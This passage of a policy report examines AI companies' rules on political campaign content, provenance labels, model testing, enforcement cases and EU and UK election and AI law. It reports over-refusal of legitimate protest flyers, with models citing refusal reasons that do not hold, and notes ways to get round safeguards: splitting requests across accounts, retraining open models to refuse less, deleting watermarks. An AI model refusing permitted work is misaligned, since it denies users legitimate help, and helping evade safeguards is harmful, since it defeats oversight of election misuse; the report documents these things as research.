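Microsoft's (2025) terms for its assistant Copilot, which took effect on 24 October 2025, forbade users to create images of other people without their permission, which the candidate in Request B has given. The terms also limited Copilot to personal use, which is unlikely to cover making campaign posters. They did not apply to the separate Microsoft 365 version for offices unless the product stated that they did.

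Microsoft accepts campaigns as customers. On a page about elections, it offers candidates and campaigns AI workshops, Copilot and a way to attach credentials to their own pictures.

### Almost no rules on flattery or fear

Of these policies, Midjourney's comes closest to a rule on emotional imagery. Midjourney includes "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" among the content it may treat as offensive, and it tells users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content". These clauses concern the reaction an image provokes, so they could apply to a completely accurate image. They matter mostly to satirists and commentators, since Midjourney already bans campaign images.

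Microsoft's business code has two clauses that sound relevant to emotional persuasion, but both are narrow. One forbids subliminal techniques that manipulate people in a harmful way, such as signals "beyond a normal person's range of perception". The burglary video doesn't match that example, because it works by letting viewers see the door handle turn. The other clause forbids exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to a version of Request C that told poor pensioners they were about to lose their homes, but someone would have to show significant harm, and it is difficult to count a changed vote as harm.

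None of these clauses limits flattery. Most of the image rules protect either the person shown, by requiring consent and banning harassment, or the audience, by banning deception. A flattering portrait of a willing candidate breaks neither kind of rule. Banning idealized pictures would also be awkward for these companies because other customers use the same tools to advertise hotels and shampoo.

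### Blocks on names and likenesses

A block on names or likenesses stops a request before an image is generated if the software finds a politician's name in the prompt or a known face in an uploaded photograph. In 2024, GZERO Media asked Midjourney for a simple image of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands. The request failed, with a message that Midjourney's "AI moderator" had flagged it as probably breaking the guidelines.

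The picture might have illustrated an article about bipartisanship without misleading anyone. A name block can't account for this, because it is triggered by who is in the picture, whatever the picture would lead people to believe. It also misses images that can be made without naming anyone. For Request B, a campaign could generate an anonymous crowd under a golden sky and paste in a real photograph of its candidate with ordinary editing software.

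Companies can restrict pictures of real people more selectively. In January 2026, xAI introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The measures did not address political pictures.

### Cartoon-style output

Under OpenAI's update of 20 October 2026, ChatGPT changes the style of certain images instead of refusing to make them. If a user asks for a picture of election officials tipping ballots into a river, ChatGPT now returns something like a cartoon. A photorealistic version could have circulated as proof of a crime. OpenAI says this approach leaves room for illustration and social commentary.

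The measure guards against false evidence but doesn't limit persuasion. A cartoon of ballots in a river can still make people angry or convince them that officials cheat. Newspapers have printed political cartoons for centuries because drawings persuade. A drawing of an endless queue might keep someone from voting. OpenAI therefore applies its bans on election interference and demobilization to cartoons as well.

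OpenAI applies the step only to images that depict election interference or may discourage voting, so it would not cover an image of a candidate in warm sunlight. The step would still suit Request B fairly well, because viewers would be unlikely to mistake a drawn crowd for a record of a real rally. The drawing would keep the sunlight, the cheering and the suggestion that everyone supports the candidate.

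### Labels, watermarks and signed metadata

These three tools give information about where a picture came from. They do not assess what it implies.

Meta puts a visible "AI info" label on ordinary posts when it detects that an AI tool generated the content, and shows whether the label is based on technical signals or the user's own disclosure. Users must disclose digitally created or altered video that is photorealistic and audio that sounds realistic. This rule doesn't cover still images, so a supporter could post the Request B poster without disclosing that it was made with AI, though Meta might detect and label it anyway. Since 1 June 2026, Meta has also been adding information to ads that it detects were made with other companies' AI tools, but it puts this in a feature called "About this ad", where many viewers will probably never look.

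An invisible watermark is a pattern in the image itself, too faint to notice but detectable by software. OpenAI has adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID system for its images. OpenAI says the watermark can survive screenshots and other changes to the picture. It carries less information than metadata can.

Signed metadata is a record attached to an image file that can state how, when and by whom the image was created or edited. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and companies often call the records Content Credentials. The generator writes the record and adds a cryptographic signature. Software can later check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed data. A screenshot normally doesn't include the record, which is why OpenAI uses both systems. OpenAI is also previewing a public tool that checks an image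 for either one.

Microsoft told a US senator in 2024 that it attached these credentials to all images from its most popular consumer generators. In the same letter, it described a pilot that let campaigns in the US and the EU sign their own authentic material. Signing lets an honest campaign show that a real photograph came from its office, which is the technology's most direct benefit for such a campaign. Adobe and xAI forbid users to remove provenance data, and Microsoft's business code forbids detecting it in order to remove it.

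For a picture that deceives no one, labels and watermarks do little more than confirm that AI made it. A viewer who learns that the crowd in a campaign's picture is synthetic may discount it, but she still won't know whether the campaign meant it as decoration or as a claim about turnout. A real photograph carries no AI watermark and can mislead her more, for example if it shows a hall cropped to hide the empty rows, or last year's rally captioned with this year's date.

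Provenance marks could put truthful AI images at a disadvantage. OpenAI welcomes the idea that social media companies might use these marks when deciding which civic content to recommend. If a platform showed marked images to fewer people, a truthful AI poster could reach a smaller audience than the cropped photograph.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people can run the model on their own computers. The developer can attach a licence, but it doesn't handle those users' requests.

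Meta's Llama models, which write text, come with such conditions. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to violate the law or other people's rights. The policy for the earlier Llama 3.1 also forbids users to represent outputs as human-generated or to facilitate false online engagement, such as fake reviews. A campaign could write the hospital script with Llama without breaching these clauses, but writing it with Meta's own assistant would breach the assistant's terms.

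Other developers have released models under licences with no clause on political content. Alibaba published its image generator Qwen-Image in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit how people use the software. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, chose the same licence for FLUX.1 [schnell] a year earlier but restricted the more capable FLUX.1 [dev] to non-commercial use. The Chinese company Moonshot released its language model Kimi K2 in 2025 under a slightly modified MIT licence, which is also permissive but requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Later models from these companies may have different licences.

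Even a strict licence would be harder to enforce than a block in a hosted service. Midjourney can refuse a forbidden prompt and close the customer's account if they keep trying. Meta can't see what someone types into a copy of Llama at home. It relies on people to report violations by email, which means somebody has to notice the finished text and suspect which model wrote it. Meta would then have to identify the user before it could withdraw the licence or sue, and the downloaded copy would still work. The user can also retrain a model to refuse less, or delete the part of the software that adds a watermark.

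A licence can still deter people who have something to lose. A national party with lawyers, for example, may not want to breach a contract in the middle of a campaign. Firms that host downloadable models for others can add their own filters, and they are easier to find than a volunteer running one on a powerful home computer.

The table shows how the written rules apply to Request B, assuming the candidate has consented and no viewer mistakes the crowd for a real one.

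| Company or product | Kind of rule | Is the poster allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Bars campaign use | No |
| Meta's AI assistant | Bars campaign use | No |
| Microsoft, business services | Bars simulated politicians, even with consent | No |
| Microsoft, consumer services | Bars deceptive images of candidates | Yes, but Copilot's 2025 terms covered only personal use |
| Google | Bars deception | Yes |
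| xAI | Silent on politics, bars deceptive impersonation | Yes |
| Adobe | Silent on politics, bars harmful deception | Yes |
| Runway | Silent on politics, requires consent and bars misleading others | Yes |
| Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 [schnell], run privately | Licence without limits on use | Yes |

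## Do models follow these rules in practice?

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude refuses deceptive election requests almost every time. ChatGPT has been much less consistent about honest campaign messages. In the summer of 2026 it wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers, which OpenAI forbids, and weeks later it refused the same request. Campaigns used both companies' products throughout the US midterms, and neither company can easily tell which of the campaigns' requests break its rules.

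### Anthropic's 600 prompts

In April 2026 Anthropic tested two Claude models on 600 election prompts based on how people talk to Claude. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as "creating campaign content." A model had to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones, so one that refused everything would have scored 50%. Anthropic reported scores of 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99.8%, or about one mistake, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

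Scores this high suggest that the two halves were easy to tell apart. A request for fake voting dates belongs in one and a stump speech in the other. The burglary video, with its accurate figure and turning door handle, is harder to place. Anthropic has almost no rule against accurate material that frightens people out of proportion to the facts, so a tester would have no agreed right answer to score against. The results are therefore little guide to how Claude handles requests that are truthful but arguably manipulative.

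Claude did somewhat worse in longer simulated conversations, in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions once a model is released, so failures in real use may be rarer.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. Training and safeguards were therefore the main things keeping the models from doing much of this work.

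### What people ask Claude for

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 real conversations from a single week rather than prompts chosen for a test. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations if that share applies to the whole sample.

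The figure is reassuring about deception, but it doesn't measure how much campaign persuasion Claude writes. An honest attack advertisement breaks no election rule, so it would not count. A campaign's supplier may also use Claude through its own software rather than Claude.ai. Anthropic did the analysis while its clause against personalised targeting was still in force, so some of the few violations might be allowed today.

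Political use of Claude rose as the 2026 US midterms approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about politics, with more than 5% about elections or voting. It describes misuse as rare. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood.

### Outside audits

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech, tested whether 16 models from six developers obey their makers' published specifications. The researchers divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write test prompts for each, keeping 20 per statement. Three of the tested models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then judged whether each model's answers complied, including their own.

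GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79% on OpenAI's specification according to the paper's introduction, but 74% according to its results section. It scored lower on some important statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. The older GPT-4o followed OpenAI's specification more closely than GPT-4.1 did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's specification at the time.

These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked prompts that ranged from easy to difficult. With 20 prompts per statement, one answer shifts a model's score on that statement by five points. The researchers also found that a statement's exact wording could lead the judges to fail an answer that respected its spirit. Both the models and the version of the Model Spec are now out of date. GPT-4.1's weak result on political manipulation is still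 worth noting, because the comparison is with the same model's results on other rules, measured the same way.

Rule violations are particularly hard to identify in responses to campaign requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines prompts that testers had used to check OpenAI's older rule against targeted campaign materials. One prompt asked for campaign materials based on the interests of "various demographic groups". Llama 3 interpreted this as a marketing campaign, which a rule about politics doesn't cover. Another asked for talking points for a speech in favour of a policy, which someone might want without being part of a campaign. Testers who count every helpful answer to such prompts as a violation will overstate how often models break the rules.

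Audits also go out of date quickly, because companies often change their policies and models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks over time what models refuse to discuss, using more than 400 social issues.

### The same prompt, different answers

In 2023 the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, and for a case to convince a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. OpenAI's rules already prohibited campaign material aimed at specific demographics. Engadget reported that ChatGPT immediately produced both, including a message urging the suburban women to prioritize economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for their families.

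The newspaper repeated the exercise in 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the results. In late July and early August, reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they tried the same prompt around the start of September, it declined to write messages "specifically targeted at a demographic group such as moms" and offered general fundraising language instead.

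That refusal is the main change since 2023. OpenAI has since added a targeting rule to the Model Spec, and ChatGPT now at least sometimes refuses requests because they name an audience. OpenAI may have changed something between the two tests in 2026, but chance could also explain the difference, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. In another of the Post's tests, ChatGPT wrote an email asking for donations to a named candidate, then refused the same request later that day.

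The email may be a harder case for ChatGPT than the texts for mothers, because the Model Spec allows an untargeted email but the usage policy does not. A model that has learned from both could plausibly either write the email or refuse.

Models can reliably refuse persuasion requests when the topic itself is off limits. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. In campaign writing, the topic doesn't show whether a request is forbidden, and a speech that OpenAI allows may contain the same sentences as an email that it forbids.

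### What campaigns did in 2026

Campaign finance records show who paid for AI but not what they used it for. According to the Post's analysis, 39 congressional candidates and around 30 parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The Republican National Committee spent the most, at roughly $9,700. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes and Super PACs* found that a pro-gambling committee in Texas had paid Anthropic $2,614.

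OpenAI lets campaigns use its models for budgets, research and speeches, so paying for a subscription breaks no rule. But two candidates wrote in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. The Post's account, as Slashdot quotes it, mentions no action against either candidate. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the newspaper that people mostly use AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts, and that nobody is going to announce it. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of respondents used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, mainly for internal tasks.

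Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that campaigns short of money had rapidly adopted AI tools, often without the candidates speaking publicly about it.

Other campaigns put AI in direct contact with voters. In Washington, D.C., people could phone mayoral candidate Vincent Orange's campaign and hear AI-powered answers in his voice about why he was running, according to The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI*. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes campaigns using bots, trained to sound like a candidate, to exchange personalised texts with voters. Neither practice requires a false claim about policy. OpenAI's rules forbid both, while Anthropic's would allow them if the campaign didn't hide that voters were interacting with AI.

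Some people in the political texting industry object to the bots. Justice, who works for a conventional texting company, told OPB that campaigns should immediately tell voters when they are talking to a persuasive bot (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). Justice added that a disclaimer would help a great deal but would defeat the purpose. Conventional firms have a commercial interest in objecting, but the point about disclaimers holds regardless, because a bot that imitates a candidate is less useful to a campaign once voters know it is a bot.

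Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, also uses AI to create hundreds of variants of an advertisement for its clients, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton paid for a 40-second AI-generated clip of a rival Republican, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) called it obviously fabricated. Like the Gottheimer boxing video, the clip avoids being deceptive only as long as everyone recognizes that it is fabricated.

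### When companies act

The enforcement that OpenAI has publicised has mostly concerned concealment or openly announced products. In August 2026 it banned a group of Russian accounts promoting a supposed Israeli think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines the offence as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion without revealing who is behind it, which does not cover a campaign that signs its own emails. In late October the company also set up an election "war room" to watch for uses that violated its terms, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*.

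OpenAI has acted against open campaigning. In 2023 it stopped the Washington company FiscalNote from pitching ChatGPT for political work. The dispute arose from how FiscalNote described its products, one of which sends hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. OpenAI did not object to another product, which coached grassroots groups on improving their emails.

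In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reported that the group behind it planned to try again with an open-source model. That June, OpenAI shut down tools for two AI "candidates". One was a chatbot that a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, wanted to put on the ballot for mayor, according to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024).

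All of these projects had a name and a public description. A campaign worker who asks ChatGPT for Tuesday's fundraising email has neither.

### Why violations are hard to detect

Request C, the forty property-tax messages, is easy to recognise because it asks for everything at once. A campaign could instead have eight staff members request five versions each from their own accounts. Each staff member would look like someone polishing a few paragraphs about tax. The campaign could also split the work between two companies, so that neither would have the full set.

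In 2023, OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large amounts of text related to campaigns or lobbying. Such a tool is much more likely to catch a supplier that produces hundreds of variants through one account than a local candidate who writes one forbidden email a week.

Leaving out the audience is even simpler. ChatGPT refused to write for "moms", but a campaign could ask for a text about childcare costs and school safety and then send it only to mothers. The request would not mention an audience, because the campaign would do the targeting in its mailing software. A rule that depends on the wording of a request mainly stops people who openly describe their plans.

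Companies can look for patterns across conversations. In 2024 Anthropic used a tool called Clio, which condenses conversations into topic clusters, to study how people used Claude around the US election. A cluster of near-identical tax messages might reveal a project that would not be visible in any single conversation. But the messages could equally come from forty unrelated candidates with similar views, and the company would need information from outside the conversations to tell which.

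When violations are rare, a filter's false alarms can also outnumber the violations it catches. In Anthropic's October sample of 250,000 conversations, the 0.51% on elections would be about 1,275, with perhaps five violations among them. A filter that caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 13 innocent conversations, more than twice the number of real violations. The ratio would be worse for a rule against manipulation, because even human reviewers might disagree about what counts.

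### Refusing too much, or unevenly

Refusing to write an honest leaflet is also a mistake, but a less visible one, because no leaflet is produced. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for such refusals in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it.

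The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the user. Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to write a flyer about the king. Some models' replies cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the same kind of flyer about President Trump or King Charles. The Board used a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause. It warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real one.

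14% of the requests for protest flyers failed even where criticism of the government is lawful and ordinary. That rate is a concern because protest flyers, though not campaign advertisements, are similar to them.

The equivalent problem within one country would be a model that helps one party more than another. If it refused 5% of requests from one side and 15% from the other, the average of 10% would not show the difference. A tester could find it by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the candidate's name and party. The Post's 2023 prompts, one for Trump and one for Biden, were close to such a pair, but they also differed in audience. ChatGPT answered both.

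Anthropic runs a broader test of even-handedness, in which a model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. The test can therefore detect half-hearted help as well as refusal. In April 2026 Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. These averages don't show whether the remaining few per cent favoured one side, but Anthropic has published its method and data so that others can check.

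Even a neutral model could affect the parties differently, because they use AI to different degrees. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists had adopted it much faster than Democrats. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though not Gemini. Strict enforcement by OpenAI would therefore probably have hindered Republican campaigns more. Lax enforcement puts any campaign that obeys the rules at a disadvantage if its opponent does not.

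## What do European rules demand of political persuasion that is not false?

European Union law lets a campaign frighten voters with accurate figures and show its candidate in a flattering light. It limits the personal data a campaign may use to choose its audience, makes publishers disclose who paid for political ads, and requires labels on realistic synthetic pictures. Unlike a company's usage policy, these rules apply whichever generator a campaign uses. Most of them come from two laws, one on political advertising and one on AI.

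### Labels on political advertisements

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers any message by or for a party, candidate, office-holder or campaign organisation, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or legislation. A candidate's video about the hospital closure counts, and so does one that a nurses' union pays for.

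The definition excludes personal opinions, newspaper editorials that nobody paid for, and official information on how to vote. The labelling rules also exclude unpaid social media posts, unless a third party paid the person posting.

Each advertisement needs a prominent label that identifies it as political and shows the sponsor, the election and any use of targeting. A longer notice, which can sit behind a link, gives the amount spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from outside the EU. The sponsor must supply accurate details. The publisher must display them and withdraw the advertisement if it can't quickly complete any missing details. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

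None of these requirements concerns what the advertisement argues or how it argues. The Regulation "shall not affect the content of political advertisements", so the burglary video with the turning door handle would comply once it had a label and a notice. Member states may still have their own laws on content.

### Consent for targeting

The Regulation is much stricter about data. A campaign or platform may use personal data to target online political advertising only under three conditions:

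- It collected the data from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- It does not build profiles from sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or political opinions.

The ban on sensitive profiling applies even when people consent. It covers guesses too, so a campaign that sorts people into likely conservatives and likely socialists is profiling their political opinions, even if it sorts them wrongly. The European Union also bans targeting with the data of anyone known to be at least a year below the voting age.

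Request C, the forty property-tax messages, would almost certainly fail these conditions if the campaign sent them online. A voter file draws on registers and other sources, not on data that voters gave the campaign for this purpose, and campaigns need consent even if the data is public. The rules also cover a campaign that sends its own emails without hiring anyone. An exemption lets parties write to their members and subscribers, for example by sending them all the same newsletter. Parties lose the exemption if they use personal data to decide who gets which message, so sending forty versions would require separate consent.

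A campaign can still choose an audience without using personal data, for example by advertising a new rail line on a website for commuters. The targeting conditions apply only online, so they don't cover printed leaflets. General data protection law does cover leaflets if the campaign uses personal data to distribute them.

In the preamble, lawmakers warn that campaigns can use data to find people's vulnerabilities and reach them when they are most receptive, and they mention a right "not to be manipulated". But they chose to regulate the data rather than the message. A regulator can check a consent record without deciding how much fear an 8% rise in burglaries justifies. The drawback is that a harmless tailored leaflet about bus passes can break the law, while a grossly alarming video shown to everyone does not.

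How the Regulation applies to generators is less clear. Targeting begins when someone uses personal data to decide who receives an advertisement, so writing forty versions of one is not targeting. The Regulation covers paid services that prepare political advertisements but exempts "purely ancillary" ones, such as graphic design, if they have no direct influence on an advertisement's content or presentation. A generator that writes the whole text hardly fits that description. If a generator did count as an advertising service, its maker would have to keep records of political orders for seven years. The Regulation requires campaigns to disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver an advertisement, but not whether they used it to write or draw one.

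### Google and Meta stop selling political advertisements

Google announced its withdrawal from political advertising in the EU almost a year before the rules applied. Writing for the company in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) argued that the rules' definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to millions of advertisements, and that no dependable data existed on local elections across 27 countries. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected more to the limits on targeting, which it called a threat to personalised advertising. It stopped delivering political advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, but politicians may still publish unpaid posts on its platforms.

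One weakness in Google's argument is that a company refusing political advertisements must still identify them. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) adopts the Regulation's definition, which the company had found unworkable. Leaving the market does spare both companies the work of collecting consent and publishing notices.

The bans have not kept all political advertisements off the platforms. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes a study of Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026, in which researchers searched advertising libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 advertisements that had run on Meta's platforms despite the ban, many of them bought through candidates' official accounts. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed fewer than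 1% of the advertisements while they were running, but after the researchers met the company, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. On Google, which verifies advertisers' identities, the researchers found only one offender.

Google did worse in Hungary, which voted in April 2026. According to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), monitors reported 15 advertisements to Google that closely matched material Meta had already taken down, and Google removed none. Identity checks may be better at keeping out candidates than groups whose names are not obviously political.

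On Facebook, a page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") ran 121 paid advertisements for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta removed advertisements one at a time, and the page nearly always reposted the same video within a day. Liberties, a European civil rights network, counted 183 political advertisements, worth at least €200,000, that one pro-government group ran after Meta's ban. Meta classified 84% of them as political, but often only after many voters had seen them.

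Meta's ban has also blocked advertisements that were not political campaigning. Staff at the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf told SEE Check, for *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*, that Meta at first approved none of their advertisements, though they later managed to relaunch their advertising campaigns.

Before state elections in September 2026, German parties shifted spending to events, regional newspapers and their own online content, according to campaigners in three states interviewed for *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026). One analyst counted 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election. Several interviewees liked that posters reach supporters and opponents alike, but many missed being able to advertise only within a candidate's district.

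Commentators disagree about who gained from the bans. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that they helped the far right. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 federal election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Without advertisements, unpaid posts mattered more, and the feeds that distribute them favour emotional material. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, sets out a more optimistic view, in which a ban reduces the advantage of well-funded parties. Both views could describe the same change in Germany, since the AfD had bought much less advertising than its main rivals. Neither account isolates the effect of the bans on votes, and AlgoSoc notes that research finds that political advertising has fairly small effects.

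The Regulation's transparency system is also unfinished. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reported that a public archive of online political advertisements opened as a voluntary pilot on 12 October 2026. Publishers do not have to use it until the European Commission, the EU's executive, launches the full version, and it had not set a date for the launch.

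### When persuasion by AI becomes illegal manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule on manipulation itself. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited supplying or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
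3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A manipulative technique can qualify without deceiving anyone, as in Anthropic's usage policy. A campaign chatbot that identified anxious voters and played on their anxiety every night might satisfy the first three elements even if all its statements were accurate.

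The fourth condition, the harm threshold, would usually keep it outside the prohibition. The Commission has in mind physical, psychological and financial harms, and a vote for another candidate is none of these. A chatbot that drove a vulnerable voter into a breakdown could meet the threshold. Article 5(1)(b) also prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it has the same harm threshold.

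The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system that distorts behaviour breaks the law only if it goes beyond lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that people get accurate, relevant information and can still weigh it up. The hospital script easily meets this standard. Request C is harder to classify, because each voter sees accurate information but doesn't know what the other 39 groups received.

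Article 5 of the Act refers to the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the preamble states that an intention to cause harm is not necessary. Lawyers have read the guidelines differently on intent. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the supplier or user of the system must intend to cause significant harm. But the guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025) points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so the Act should prevail.

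Article 5 is also hard to apply to a generator that only drafts text, because it concerns an AI system that "deploys" a manipulative technique. A chatbot arguing with a voter plainly does so, but when Claude writes a script and a candidate reads it out, the candidate is the one addressing the audience.

### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Suppliers may still sell these systems, but they must assess and reduce risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight.

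The entry exempts systems whose output voters are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organise a campaign's logistics. Software that plans canvassing routes is therefore exempt, while a chatbot that promotes a candidate to voters is not. It is unclear whether software that drafts the forty property-tax messages is exempt. Voters read its words, but perhaps only after staff have edited them, and the Act does not specify how much editing would make the exposure indirect.

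A system's intended use depends on what its supplier says in instructions and marketing. OpenAI forbids campaign messaging at scale, so it can argue that ChatGPT is not intended to influence votes. Anthropic now permits much more campaign work, but it does not market Claude for that purpose either. A campaign that turned a general model into a chatbot for winning votes could take on the supplier's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

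These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. That is probably too late to cover the elections due in France, Spain, Italy and Poland in 2027.

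### Labels on synthetic media

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The amendments postponed one of these rules, the requirement that generators mark their output, until 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market by 2 August.

The company that supplies the generator must put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, on its synthetic text, images, audio and video. Suppliers must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In the EU, the phone line that answered in Vincent Orange's voice in Washington would need a notice that callers were dealing with AI.

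Whoever uses the generator, here the campaign, must tell viewers about a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as media made or altered by AI that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A photorealistic version of Request B probably qualifies, though a watercolour version probably doesn't. The photorealistic version probably qualifies even though the candidate agreed to it and the poster makes no explicit claim about attendance. For evidently satirical or creative work, such as the Gottheimer boxing video, a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

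Campaigns must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most campaign leaflets could meet that exception. The AI Act's disclosure rules are therefore stricter for realistic pictures than for text.

### Who carries which duty

| Who | Advertising Regulation | AI Act |
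|---|---|---|
| Company that supplies the generator | Unclear, unless it counts as an advertising service | Mark synthetic output, identify chatbots as AI, supply no prohibited system |
| Campaign | Declare the advertisement political, give accurate details, meet the conditions for any targeting it controls | Disclose deepfakes and some unreviewed text, use no prohibited system |
| Publisher that sells the space | Add the label and notice, handle complaints | None merely for publishing |
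| Large online platform | The publisher's duties, the conditions for targeting it controls, and a public archive of the advertisements | None merely for publishing |

### The United Kingdom

The UK has adopted neither law. Under its Elections Act 2022, digital campaign material must carry an imprint with the name and address of the person responsible for publishing it and of anyone they are acting for. The rule covers paid political advertisements from anyone, and unpaid election material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners. It therefore applies to ordinary posts that EU labelling rules leave out, but the imprint does not show spending or targeting.

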